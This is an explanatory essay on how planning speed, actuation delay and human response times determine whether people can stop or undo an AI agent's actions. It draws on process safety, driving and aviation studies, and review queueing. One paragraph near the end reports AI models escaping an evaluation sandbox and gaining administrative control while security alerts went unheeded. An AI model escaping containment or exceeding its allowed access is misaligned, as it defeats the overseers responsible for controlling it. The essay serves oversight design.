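# How planning speed and actuation delay determine when people can intervene in AI actions

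## The time between a decision and its effect

The intervention window of an action is the period in which a person's decision can still change the outcome. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools, for example by editing files, paying invoices or moving a robot arm. Some actions take effect within milliseconds, while others take hours or weeks because a lorry has to drive somewhere or a cell culture has to grow. How long a person has to prevent, stop or undo an action depends on these delays, how fast people respond, and how many actions the agent has under way at once.

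Human oversight requires time between an AI system's decision and its effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when the risks call for it. By this definition, someone who can watch the system but has no time to act is not overseeing it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) ties real-time oversight to relative speed, because a person must be able to step in before the harm appears. Nobody can do that with something like the low-level control of a car's fuel injection.

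### The timeline of one action

When an agent finishes a plan, nothing in the world has changed yet, and the plan may wait before it is released, meaning that the agent or the software around it sends the plan for execution. The first effect, such as a valve moving or a payment leaving an account, comes after a further delay. The effects then spread until they reach the point of no return, after which nobody can undo the harm at acceptable cost. People have to decide in advance what cost they would accept. A firm that will pay for an overnight courier has a later point of no return than one that won't.

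Six durations describe the sequence.

| Symbol | Name | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Hold | Plan ready | Release |
| L | Actuation latency | Release | First effect |
| E | Spread time | First effect | Point of no return |
| D | Detection delay | First effect | First signal a person could notice |
| R | Response time | Plan or signal reaches a person | The person's decision |
| S | Stop latency | Stop command | Stop takes hold |

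H, L and E describe successive parts of the action, while D, R and S describe the people and equipment that watch it.

An accident at a railway station shows why R and S need separate symbols. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and became trapped in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later. S was close to zero, but R was over twenty minutes. The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which addresses S but does not shorten R. With AI agents, S can also be long because, as Perez points out, stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. S then lasts until the last branch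 has stopped.

### Five places for a checkpoint

A person can intervene at five points on this timeline. The first is an *advance limit*, a bound on speed, place, spending or scope that someone sets before the AI plans anything. Engineers govern fuel injection this way, by programming the limits.

*Plan review* is a check of the finished plan before release. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse system in which an AI component decides to reorder an item, and a manager can adjust the timing or quantity before the order proceeds. If the order has gone out but the supplier has not packed anything, the manager can still cancel it, which is a *recall*.

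A *halt* stops an action whose effects have begun. The stop can be temporary. In another of Herrmann's examples, a driver pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers walks past, then lets the car continue. A halt does not undo what the action has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilisational harm, observes that once effects have passed into other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences intact. Those consequences require *repair*, which restores or compensates after the effects are complete, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer.

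### Two conditions

To find out whether a recall can work, start a clock when the plan is ready and assume that a person receives it at that moment. The person decides at time R, and the stop takes hold at R + S. Meanwhile the release comes at H and the first effect at H + L. The stop arrives in time if

**R + S ≤ H + L** (recall condition).

If the person decides before release, the checkpoint is a plan review, and a rule that nothing goes out without a verdict extends H until the person has finished. If the person decides after release, they need a channel that can still reach the action. Someone who first sees the plan at release has missed the hold and has only L in which to respond. In every case, the person has only the plan to judge from.

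For a halt, start the clock at the first effect. The first signal comes at D, the decision at D + R, and the stop takes hold at D + R + S. The point of no return lies at E, so the halt succeeds if

**D + R + S ≤ E** (halt condition).

In this case, the person judges from effects, which are better evidence than a plan, but some of the harm has already happened. H and L do not appear in the formula for this case, so even a week of actuation latency does not help a person who starts looking only when the alarm sounds.

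Planning time, P, appears in neither condition because it cancels out. If all times are measured from when someone gives the AI its task, the plan is ready at P, the recall takes hold at P + R + S, and the first effect comes at P + H + L. P is on both sides of the recall condition, so it cancels. In the halt condition, P + H + L is on both sides and cancels too. If H, L and E stay the same, a person has as much time to intervene when the AI plans for two seconds as when it plans for two days.

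### A worked example

In a hypothetical fish farm, an AI agent schedules tank cleaning. It plans to drain tank 7, which an outdated record lists as empty but which holds several thousand trout. The farm's software holds every plan for one minute before releasing it. Once draining starts, the trout survive for 45 minutes (E), and the low-water alarm sounds after 20 minutes (D). The manager needs 12 minutes to work out what is happening (R) and 3 more to get the draining cancelled or the valve shut (S).

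On one farm, a motor opens the drain valve two seconds after release. On another, the release sends a work order to a crew, who open the valve by hand four hours later.

| | Motorised valve, L = 2 seconds | Hand-operated valve, L = 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recall needs 15 min (R + S) | H + L = 1 min 2 s: impossible | H + L = 4 h 1 min: possible |
| Halt needs 35 min (D + R + S) | E = 45 min: possible | E = 45 min: possible |

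A halt has the same result on both farms. If the alarm sat lower in the tank and sounded after 35 minutes, a halt would need 50 minutes and would fail on both. The manager with the hand-operated valve could still recall the order, but the manager with the motorised valve would have to act earlier, either by lengthening the hold to about 15 minutes or by setting a limit in advance, such as a rule that the agent may never drain a tank whose feeder is running.

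The four hours also guarantee less than the table suggests, because meeting the recall condition means only that there is time to object. A manager who checks the plan to "drain tank 7" against the same outdated record will approve it.

### What faster planning changes

Planning time cancels out only if the other durations stay the same, and in practice fast planning changes them. A purchasing clerk who finishes an order on Thursday afternoon may leave it in a tray for the Friday morning run. This creates an unplanned hold of about sixteen hours, during which a colleague could notice an extra zero. An agent that releases each plan on completion removes this hold.

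Faster planning also increases the number of actions open to recall at any moment, which equals the rate of new plans times H + L. With a four-hour window, a supervisor has eight open actions to think about at two plans an hour, and 480 at 120 plans an hour. Each action may satisfy the recall condition on its own, but one person cannot start on all of them at once, and the time a plan spends in the review queue adds to R. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same practical difficulty with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, particularly where they interact with other agents and subagents.

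A plan can change while someone is reviewing it. An agent that replans every five seconds can produce 120 versions during a ten-minute review, so an approval means little unless it applies to one fixed version.

An approved action can become inadmissible before it takes effect because conditions change, even if the action itself does not. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated systems that adjust their own settings, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They kept each proposed action unchanged and applied the same admissibility rule at approval and again eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals no longer held at the second check, although no attacker had interfered. A filter that estimated how long each approval would stay valid reduced the range to 0–1.8%, though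 the lower rate may partly come from blocking more actions.

A simulator step has no fixed length in seconds, so these percentages do not carry over to a ten-minute review, but the way they change over time is more useful. In a simulated online marketplace, the share of verdicts that flipped, in either direction, rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was already near 48% after one step and hardly changed afterwards. Quicker review would therefore help in the marketplace but do little in the sensor network, where only a fresh check at the moment of release would catch the flipped verdicts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends such a check when a person resolves a held action, with the software re-evaluating the actions that depend on it against current data before executing them.

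### Where the arithmetic comes from

Engineers in the process industries have long done this calculation under the name *process safety time*. *Process Safety Time*, an entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time an operator has to respond to an alarm by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's design limit by the rate of change. If a compressor alarm sounds at 80°C, the limit is 120°C and the temperature climbs by, say, 4 degrees a minute, the operator has ten minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act. They then refine the estimate with a dynamic simulation, since real processes rarely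 change at a steady rate. The industry guideline they cite recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes. In the three scenarios they simulated for a xylene column, the process safety time was well below that, and they concluded that an alarm with a human response could not count as protection there.

Anyone who borrows such a figure has to check which event it is measured from. EEMUA measures from the failure, which makes process safety time roughly E. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures from the trip point, where the safety system reacts, which makes it roughly E − D. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, splits the whole interval into the time to reach the trip point and the response time that remains. Mixing the conventions means counting D twice or not at all. Dearden also discusses the common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should use less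 than half of the process safety time. The rest allows for valves that stick and sensors that slow with age, so S is not constant either.

*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2007 as NUREG-1852, deals with operators who leave the control room during a fire to work valves and other equipment by hand. Its timeline starts when the fire is detected and adds the time for diagnosis, the time to carry out the action, and a margin. The total must not exceed the time available. In the symbols used here, R + S + margin ≤ E − D.

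The margin covers what a drill leaves out, such as locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, and differences between crews. NRC therefore distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. In one illustration, a crew finishes in 15 minutes when 30 would still have prevented damage, which is a margin of 100%, although NRC does not make doubling a fixed rule. The fish farm manager has 25 minutes from the original alarm and needs 15 for the halt, so the margin there looks thin by comparison, at about 67%.

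Using a single number for the time required and another for the time available hides part of the risk. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) criticizes nuclear practice for this and instead uses distributions of both times to calculate the probability of being late. Even an operator with enough time will sometimes fail. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, limits the risk reduction from an operator's response to an alarm in the low-integrity class to a factor of 10.

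### Delay and reversibility

A long actuation latency does not make an action easy to undo. A forestry contractor may arrive three weeks after the order, but the trees cannot be restored once they are cut. A change to a private file takes milliseconds, and its owner can reverse it from a saved copy. L is the time before an action first affects the world, while reversibility affects E and how difficult the damage is to repair. If people can undo an action completely at any time, it has no point of no return, and any response is fast enough for a halt. If the first effect is already final, as when a confidential email reaches the wrong person, E is zero and no halt can succeed, so the outcome depends entirely on H + L.

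*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for (such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee), and those that are irreversible, such as settling a payment. Once an agent has carried out an action, what it takes to reverse it depends on its class and not on the planner's skill, so better planning afterwards cannot undo a final effect. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it correctly places the remedy in the design of the tools and the order of the steps.

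*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) says exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message fails the last condition because its readers may still know what it said. The paper also distinguishes reversibility from severity, since an action that allows compensation can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

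Their experiments on small synthetic files show that people can lose the chance to undo an agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written after the agent's edit. A merge procedure kept both when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

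## How long people take to notice, understand and stop

The fish farm calculation used a fixed time of 12 minutes for the manager to work out why tank 7 was draining. Real response times vary widely, even between people who hear the same alarm. Most of the variation comes from noticing, understanding and deciding, because the movement that follows, such as pressing a button or a brake pedal, is usually quick.

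*IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method that treats failure at each of these stages separately. An operator can miss the signal, misunderstand it, choose the wrong response or carry out the right one badly, and teams can fail to coordinate with each other. R ends with the decision, but experimenters usually stop timing at the first physical input, so their figures also include the movement.

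### Drivers who take back control

Research on automated driving has timed these stages in detail. A conditionally automated car steers and brakes while the driver does something else, but it sounds a *takeover request* when it meets a situation it cannot handle. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) analysed 89 drivers in a moving simulator at the carmaker Daimler. The drivers typed texts and searched the web on the central display while the car followed an SUV at 120 km/h. After about 26 minutes, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle, and the request sounded 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before the car would otherwise have hit that vehicle. Other cars filled the next lane, so the driver had to brake.

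On average, drivers looked at the road after 0.69 seconds and touched the steering wheel after 1.14 seconds. Neither time differed significantly between drivers who had looked up often in the preceding minute and drivers who had hardly looked up at all. But drivers who had looked up most often braked after 1.63 seconds, and those who had looked up least braked after 2.31 seconds. Since both groups touched the wheel at about the same time, the first group took roughly another half second to brake and the second took more than a second.

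The crash rate was 45% among drivers who had looked up least and 15% among those who had looked up most. Only two drivers in the experiment hit the broken-down vehicle. The others who crashed hit cars in the next lane, which suggests they reacted but chose to swerve without knowing the lane was full. The researchers had designed the emergency to provoke crashes, so these rates do not predict accidents on real roads.

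A second experiment used less urgent situations. In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016), 79 people drove for about half an hour. Most were writing an email, reading a news article or watching a video when the car signaled them to take over, while a control group of 11 had no other task. In one takeover, the lane markings faded in a curve and drivers had four seconds before the automation switched off. A gust of wind then pushed the car sideways for ten seconds.

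The distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group, but some of them then steered worse. Zeeb and colleagues measured an average distance from the lane centre of 28 cm for the news readers and 29 cm for the video watchers, against 20 cm for the control group. The video watchers were also slower to intervene. More than a third of all drivers, and 56% of the video watchers, let the four seconds run out. Among drivers who intervened in time, the video watchers took 3.02 seconds and the control group 1.86. The groups were small, so the experiment could also have missed a modest delay in the hand movement.

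The drivers' sense of distraction was a poor predictor of their performance. They rated the video as the least distracting of the three tasks, and drivers who reported high distraction performed no worse than those who reported little.

Attentive drivers were also more likely to take over before the request sounded, which response times do not capture. In the last takeover, the car slowed for roadworks about a kilometre before its lane ended, well before the request. In the control group, 36% of drivers took over between the slowdown and the request, compared with 11% of the email writers, 5% of the video watchers and none of the news readers. The drivers who took over early had shortened D as well as R by noticing the car slow down.

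Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. For ten experiments, they compared the average takeover time with the time the experimenters recommended allowing. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommendations left a further 6.00 seconds, which Liang and colleagues call the *takeover buffer*. They conclude that the best buffer can be two to three times the takeover time.

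This buffer is a design margin, not a measured recovery time, although a TinyFish article on supervising AI agents describes it as the time a person needs after responding before outcomes become acceptable. The ten recommendations also rest on different criteria, such as safety, comfort or traffic flow, and several give only a minimum. The figure supports allowing much more time than the first response takes, but the exact ratio means little outside driving.

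The review by Liang and colleagues also contains evidence that R depends on the deadline. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers with three seconds available took over after 2.07 seconds on average, while drivers with eleven seconds took 3.47. People use some of the extra time, so response times measured under a tight deadline will underestimate those under a loose one. Drivers may also mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

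Complicated surroundings also slow people down. In tests by Körber and colleagues, also in the review, young drivers without a second task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Dense traffic made the road harder to understand without making the steering wheel harder to reach.

### The chance of being too late

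Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers respond near the typical time and a few take much longer. Nuclear operators' response times show a similar pattern, and Chang reports that a lognormal distribution generally fits them better than the alternatives. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve, so a response is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it.

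Human reliability analysts use this distribution to draw a *time-reliability curve*, which gives the chance that a person misses the window:

**P(miss) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ)**

T is the time available for the response, m is the median response time, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. For a halt, T is E − D − S, the spread time minus the time taken by detection and stopping. For a recall by someone who receives the plan as soon as it is ready, T is H + L − S.

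Suppose the median response is 10 minutes and σ is 0.8. With 20 minutes available, ln(20/10) is 0.69, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.87. About 81% of a bell curve lies below that value, so the person misses the window about 19% of the time. With 5 minutes available, the result is −0.87, and the person misses the window about 81% of the time. The average response is just under 14 minutes, so a planner who compared the window only with the average would consider 20 minutes ample.

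Chang measures spread as the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. That ratio reached six in some control-room experiments, while two seems a reasonable bound for long tasks. These ratios correspond to σ values of about 1.09 and 0.42, and the example's 0.8 lies between them.

| Time available (median response 10 min) | σ = 0.42 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 95% | 81% | 74% |
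| 10 min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 min | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 40 min | under 0.1% | 4% | 10% |
| 60 min | under 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Doubling the time people have to intervene from 10 to 20 minutes removes most of the risk if their response times are consistent. If response times vary a lot, one response in twenty is too late even when people have an hour.

The fish farm's halt looks less secure on this basis. The manager has 22 minutes between the alarm and the last moment to start shutting the valve. If the median response time is 12 minutes and σ is 0.8, the manager is too late about 22% of the time. Even if the alarm sounded the moment draining began, the manager would be too late about 6% of the time.

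The curve underestimates the failure rate for long windows because it assumes that everyone eventually reaches the right decision. Some people settle on a wrong diagnosis early, and extra time does not help them much. The method Chang describes therefore calculates the chance of running out of time separately from the chance of a mistaken response. If 10% of supervisors misdiagnose the problem regardless of the time available, the failure rate at 40 minutes in the middle column rises from 4% to about 14%, and it cannot fall below 10% however long the window is.

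### Two aviation cases

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew ditched in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. For its investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots attempt to return to an airport in a simulator. In eight of 15 usable runs, the pilots turned immediately and landed on a runway.

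The simulator pilots knew what was coming, so their R was close to zero. The real crew first had to recognise what had happened and choose among several places to land. To allow for this, the investigators made one run with a 35-second delay before the turn, and that attempt failed. One run is too few to estimate a miss rate, but it illustrates how the options in an emergency can become unavailable at different times. The runway may have gone out of reach while a crew was still assessing the engines, but the river remained available for minutes.

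The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. The safety case included an assumption about R, that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

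The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, which is roughly 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees of one activation in ten.

The NTSB found that Boeing had checked its assumption about pilots' responses with simulator tests that reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, that failure also made the control column vibrate and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. Boeing's tests had not measured how pilots respond to several warnings at once.

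### What makes the response longer

Long quiet periods make people worse at noticing. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, to simulate watching a radar screen, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Drivers whose car steers itself also look away from the road for long periods. In a 2015 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, a single look at the display lasted 12.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 seconds in a field study of people who entered addresses while driving manually. The researchers found no upper limit on how long drivers looked away, though they had expected drivers to set one. The drivers had been told to do tasks on the display and faced no real danger, which probably lengthened their glances, but the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had also been looking away from the road.

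Trained professionals can miss signals too. Chang describes a simulator exercise in which one of 14 nuclear crews failed to notice that a cooling pump had stopped. The alarm panel had been dark just before, and the analysts had identified nothing that should have made the alarm hard to see. But no procedure required the crew to check, so noticing it depended on their own awareness. Chang suggests that error rates may differ considerably between signals that people must spot for themselves and signals that a procedure requires them to check. A supervisor of AI agents may therefore notice more with a scheduled check to perform than with a general duty to watch.

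The next stage, understanding, takes longer when the handover information is poor. TinyFish describes a customer-support agent, presented at the KDD 2026 conference, that passes a case to a person when the case falls outside its routines, it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or it has low confidence in its answer. The person receives the whole conversation, so they do not have to ask the customer to start again. The description does not specify whether the person also sees the agent's tool calls or what it has already promised the customer.

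A complete log can also delay intervention. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word log takes 25 minutes to read, so the 20-minute window in the earlier example would close before the person finished. A short statement of what the agent has done, what it will do next and when the effects become final would save most of that time, provided it is accurate.

Lost skill affects judgement more than speed. TinyFish cites an observational study at four endoscopy centres in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began working regularly with AI assistance. The study cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload. If the AI was the cause, the loss would show up on the time-reliability curve mainly as more wrong diagnoses, which more time does little to correct.

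Practice can shorten the response, but it also affects how much time people expect to have. In the 2016 driving experiment, the average time to touch the wheel fell from 1.74 seconds at the first takeover to 1.45 at the third. In the 2015 experiment, the emergency came after two easy takeovers with 12 seconds to spare. Zeeb and colleagues suspect that these led drivers to expect plenty of time and may have contributed to the crashes. Supervisors who have practised only with long deadlines could also respond too late in an emergency.

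### From drivers and pilots to people who supervise agents

Someone who supervises a software agent can often stop it first and investigate afterwards, whereas a driver or pilot who takes over has to control the vehicle immediately. An accounts clerk who sees a strange batch of payments can freeze them without knowing what went wrong, as long as a short freeze does little harm. In such cases R may be shorter, relative to the difficulty of the problem, than takeover experiments suggest. This advantage disappears when leaving a task half-finished is dangerous, because the supervisor then has to understand the task before stopping it.

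In other respects supervising an agent is harder. The drivers in the 2015 experiment had held a licence for 24 years on average, and they could see much of what they needed to know by looking through the windscreen. An agent's supervisor may see only a list of commands and may never have done the work by hand. Understanding then takes minutes or hours, so the half-second differences in the driving experiments are too small to matter. Nuclear operators work on a more comparable timescale, but they have trained crews and written procedures, and Chang notes that there are few response-time data even for nuclear tasks outside the control room. The skewed shape of the distribution and the gap between reacting and understanding probably carry over to software, but the values of m and σ have to be measured on the people who will do the supervising.

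Direct evidence from 2025–2026 is thin. TinyFish reports on an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, during an evaluation involving the AI company Hugging Face. Responders cut off access about 105 hours after the first command with full administrator rights outside the sandbox. The models took about 17,600 actions in that time, or roughly one every 21 seconds. Security software detected signs of the intrusion but rated them as minor and alerted nobody. The models gained administrative control of the container clusters, which run groups of programs, within 13 hours, so even a perfect response to an alert on the second day would have been too late to prevent that. The 105 hours combine D, R and S, and most of the delay seems to have come before anyone was asked to respond.

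Other figures are given in steps or documents instead of time. TinyFish cites a field study of 86 agent systems in production, which found that 68% ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Ten steps can take a few seconds or a whole afternoon, so this figure is little help in judging whether the person had time to think. TinyFish also cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which 25 of the 30 products had published no safety results of their own, so buyers have little basis for estimating how quickly their staff could step in.

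An organisation can measure its own response times. Nuclear analysts use walkthroughs, recorded training exercises and interviews with experienced operators, as *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* describes. For AI agents, a team could plant a harmless fault at a random moment in a quiet week and time how long the supervisor takes to stop the right process. If half the drills end within 10 minutes and 95% within 37, the median is 10 minutes and σ is about 0.8. A drill in which the supervisor confidently stops the wrong process should count as a failure, because counting it as a fast response would make the team look safer than it is.

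## What faster planning does to human review

Someone who reviews agents' plans usually has other plans to read first, unlike a driver in a simulator, who has one emergency to deal with. R therefore includes the time a plan waits its turn. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate that wait.

### Review as a queue

Let λ be the arrival rate, the average number of plans that reach the reviewer in an hour. Let μ be the service rate, the average number the reviewer can finish in an hour of uninterrupted work. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes plans in order of arrival. It assumes that plans arrive at random moments and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from a plan's arrival to the verdict is

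**mean time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)**

If a review takes ten minutes on average, μ is 6 an hour.

| Plans per hour (λ) | Reviewer busy | Mean wait before review | Mean time to verdict | Verdicts after more than 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 min | 20 min | 22% |
| 4.5 | 75% | 30 min | 40 min | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 50 min | 1 h | 61% |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 h 10 min | 3 h 20 min | 86% |
| 6 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing | approaches 100% |

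Going from 3 plans an hour to 5.7 nearly doubles the reviewer's work, but the average verdict takes ten times as long. This is because plans sometimes arrive together, and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to review them.

Suppose the software releases every plan after a 30-minute hold and the plan's first effect follows immediately. At 4.5 plans an hour, the reviewer has nothing to do for a quarter of the day, yet the average plan waits 30 minutes before the reviewer opens it, which uses up the entire hold. Requiring a verdict before each release would prevent plans from going out unread, but the agent would sit idle while waiting, and its owner would have a reason to want faster reviews.

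Reviews would still be slow under more favorable assumptions. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits in the table would halve, but the average verdict would still take 35 minutes at 5 plans an hour. Adding a second reviewer helps far more. With two people sharing one queue, the average time at 5.7 plans an hour drops from 3 hours 20 minutes to about 13 minutes. This improvement lasts until the number of plans doubles again.

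Faster planning can cause a queue even if the number of plans stays the same. Twelve plans spread over an eight-hour day rarely have to wait for review. If the agent delivers all 12 at nine o'clock, a reviewer who needs ten minutes for each finishes the third at 9:30 and the last at 11:00, so the 30-minute hold expires before the other nine are reviewed.

### How much people at AI companies read

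Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the few figures on review at very high volume. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected them for the safety organisation Apollo Research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them.

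Other AI models filter and summarise the 100,000 first, and most never enter a human queue, so these two numbers are not λ and μ. The 50 are what Anthropic's process passes on to people, which may be fewer than they could read. The gap between the two numbers doesn't measure missed harms either, since many flags may be false alarms. The important question is how often the filter discards something serious, but Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

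Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. The estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform and does not count engineers who check their own agents' work as they go. Anthropic reports that this review almost always happens within a week of the transcript, which is soon enough for an audit but too late to stop most software actions.

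An incident could overwhelm even this filtered system. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. People reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks to read them all, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in interactive Claude sessions spend about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Some of that time is spent waiting for review, but agents also wait for answers to questions and for their next task. The percentage can also rise when agents get faster, even if people respond just as quickly. An agent that works for two minutes and then waits for eight is idle 80% of the time. If it becomes twice as fast, it works for one minute, still waits for eight, and is idle 89% of the time.

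Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. For oversight, an agent waiting for approval may show that the hold is working.

Hochstein also relates the study's estimates of how long a person would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every intermediate note, but engineers clearly have to choose what to read, and the agents give them little help. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. If every request sounds equally urgent, the reviewer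 cannot tell which plan is closest to its release.

Employees have responded by managing their agents more. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of their interactive sessions spent coordinating and checking agents rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees have set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests, which shortens the queue for human review but adds another filter whose mistakes somebody has to find.

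### Whether review is the bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

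Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones were larger. If the service rate, μ, had stayed fixed, a queue would have formed and the number of merged changes would have levelled off. Instead, the company raised μ to keep up with the arrival rate, λ, by relying less on human review. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without a comment.

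Developers did not revert or fix a larger share of the changes afterwards. Perhaps the automated review made up for the reduced human review, or the code needed less scrutiny. But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and choose to undo it, and much of the AI-written code was just a few months old when the study ended. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and let developers decide when to adopt them, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound and their exact size as uncertain.

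A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that AI tools increased code writing more than software releases. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved code changes, by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches.

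Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one can hardly replace the other. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would use only about 2.5% more AI effort per unit of human effort.

Review is just one of the human steps. Quartz (2026) reports that developers using conversational assistants wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more code for review and made 20% more releases, so most of the gain disappeared before any reviewer saw it. Lines are a crude measure because AI tools can write wordy code, but developers also have to decide what to build and throw away what doesn't work. The smaller drop from submission to release reflects testing and scheduling as well as review. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app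 marketplaces but no rise in total usage, and faster review would not make people want more apps.

The larger study thus supports the idea that people limit output, but it does not show that review is the limiting step. The company's experience matters more for oversight because it suggests that overloaded review can become less thorough without slowing down.

### Approvals that go out of date

Conditions can change after a plan is approved, as in the simulations by Shraga and colleagues, or while it waits for review. Suppose something the plan depends on, such as a stock level or a colleague's edit, changes once every two hours on average, so the hourly rate of change r is 0.5. If λ plans arrive an hour and the reviewer can handle μ = 6, the chance of a change between a plan's arrival and the reviewer's decision is r/(r + μ − λ). That chance is 14% when 3 plans arrive an hour, 33% at 5 and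 63% at 5.7.

Most of this is avoidable if the software updates each plan when the reviewer opens it. Then only changes during the review itself matter, and the share falls to about 8% however long the queue is. The reviewer still has to look at those plans again. At 5 new plans an hour, the repeats raise the total to about 5.4 reviews an hour and the average time in the queue and review from one hour to roughly 1 hour 40 minutes.

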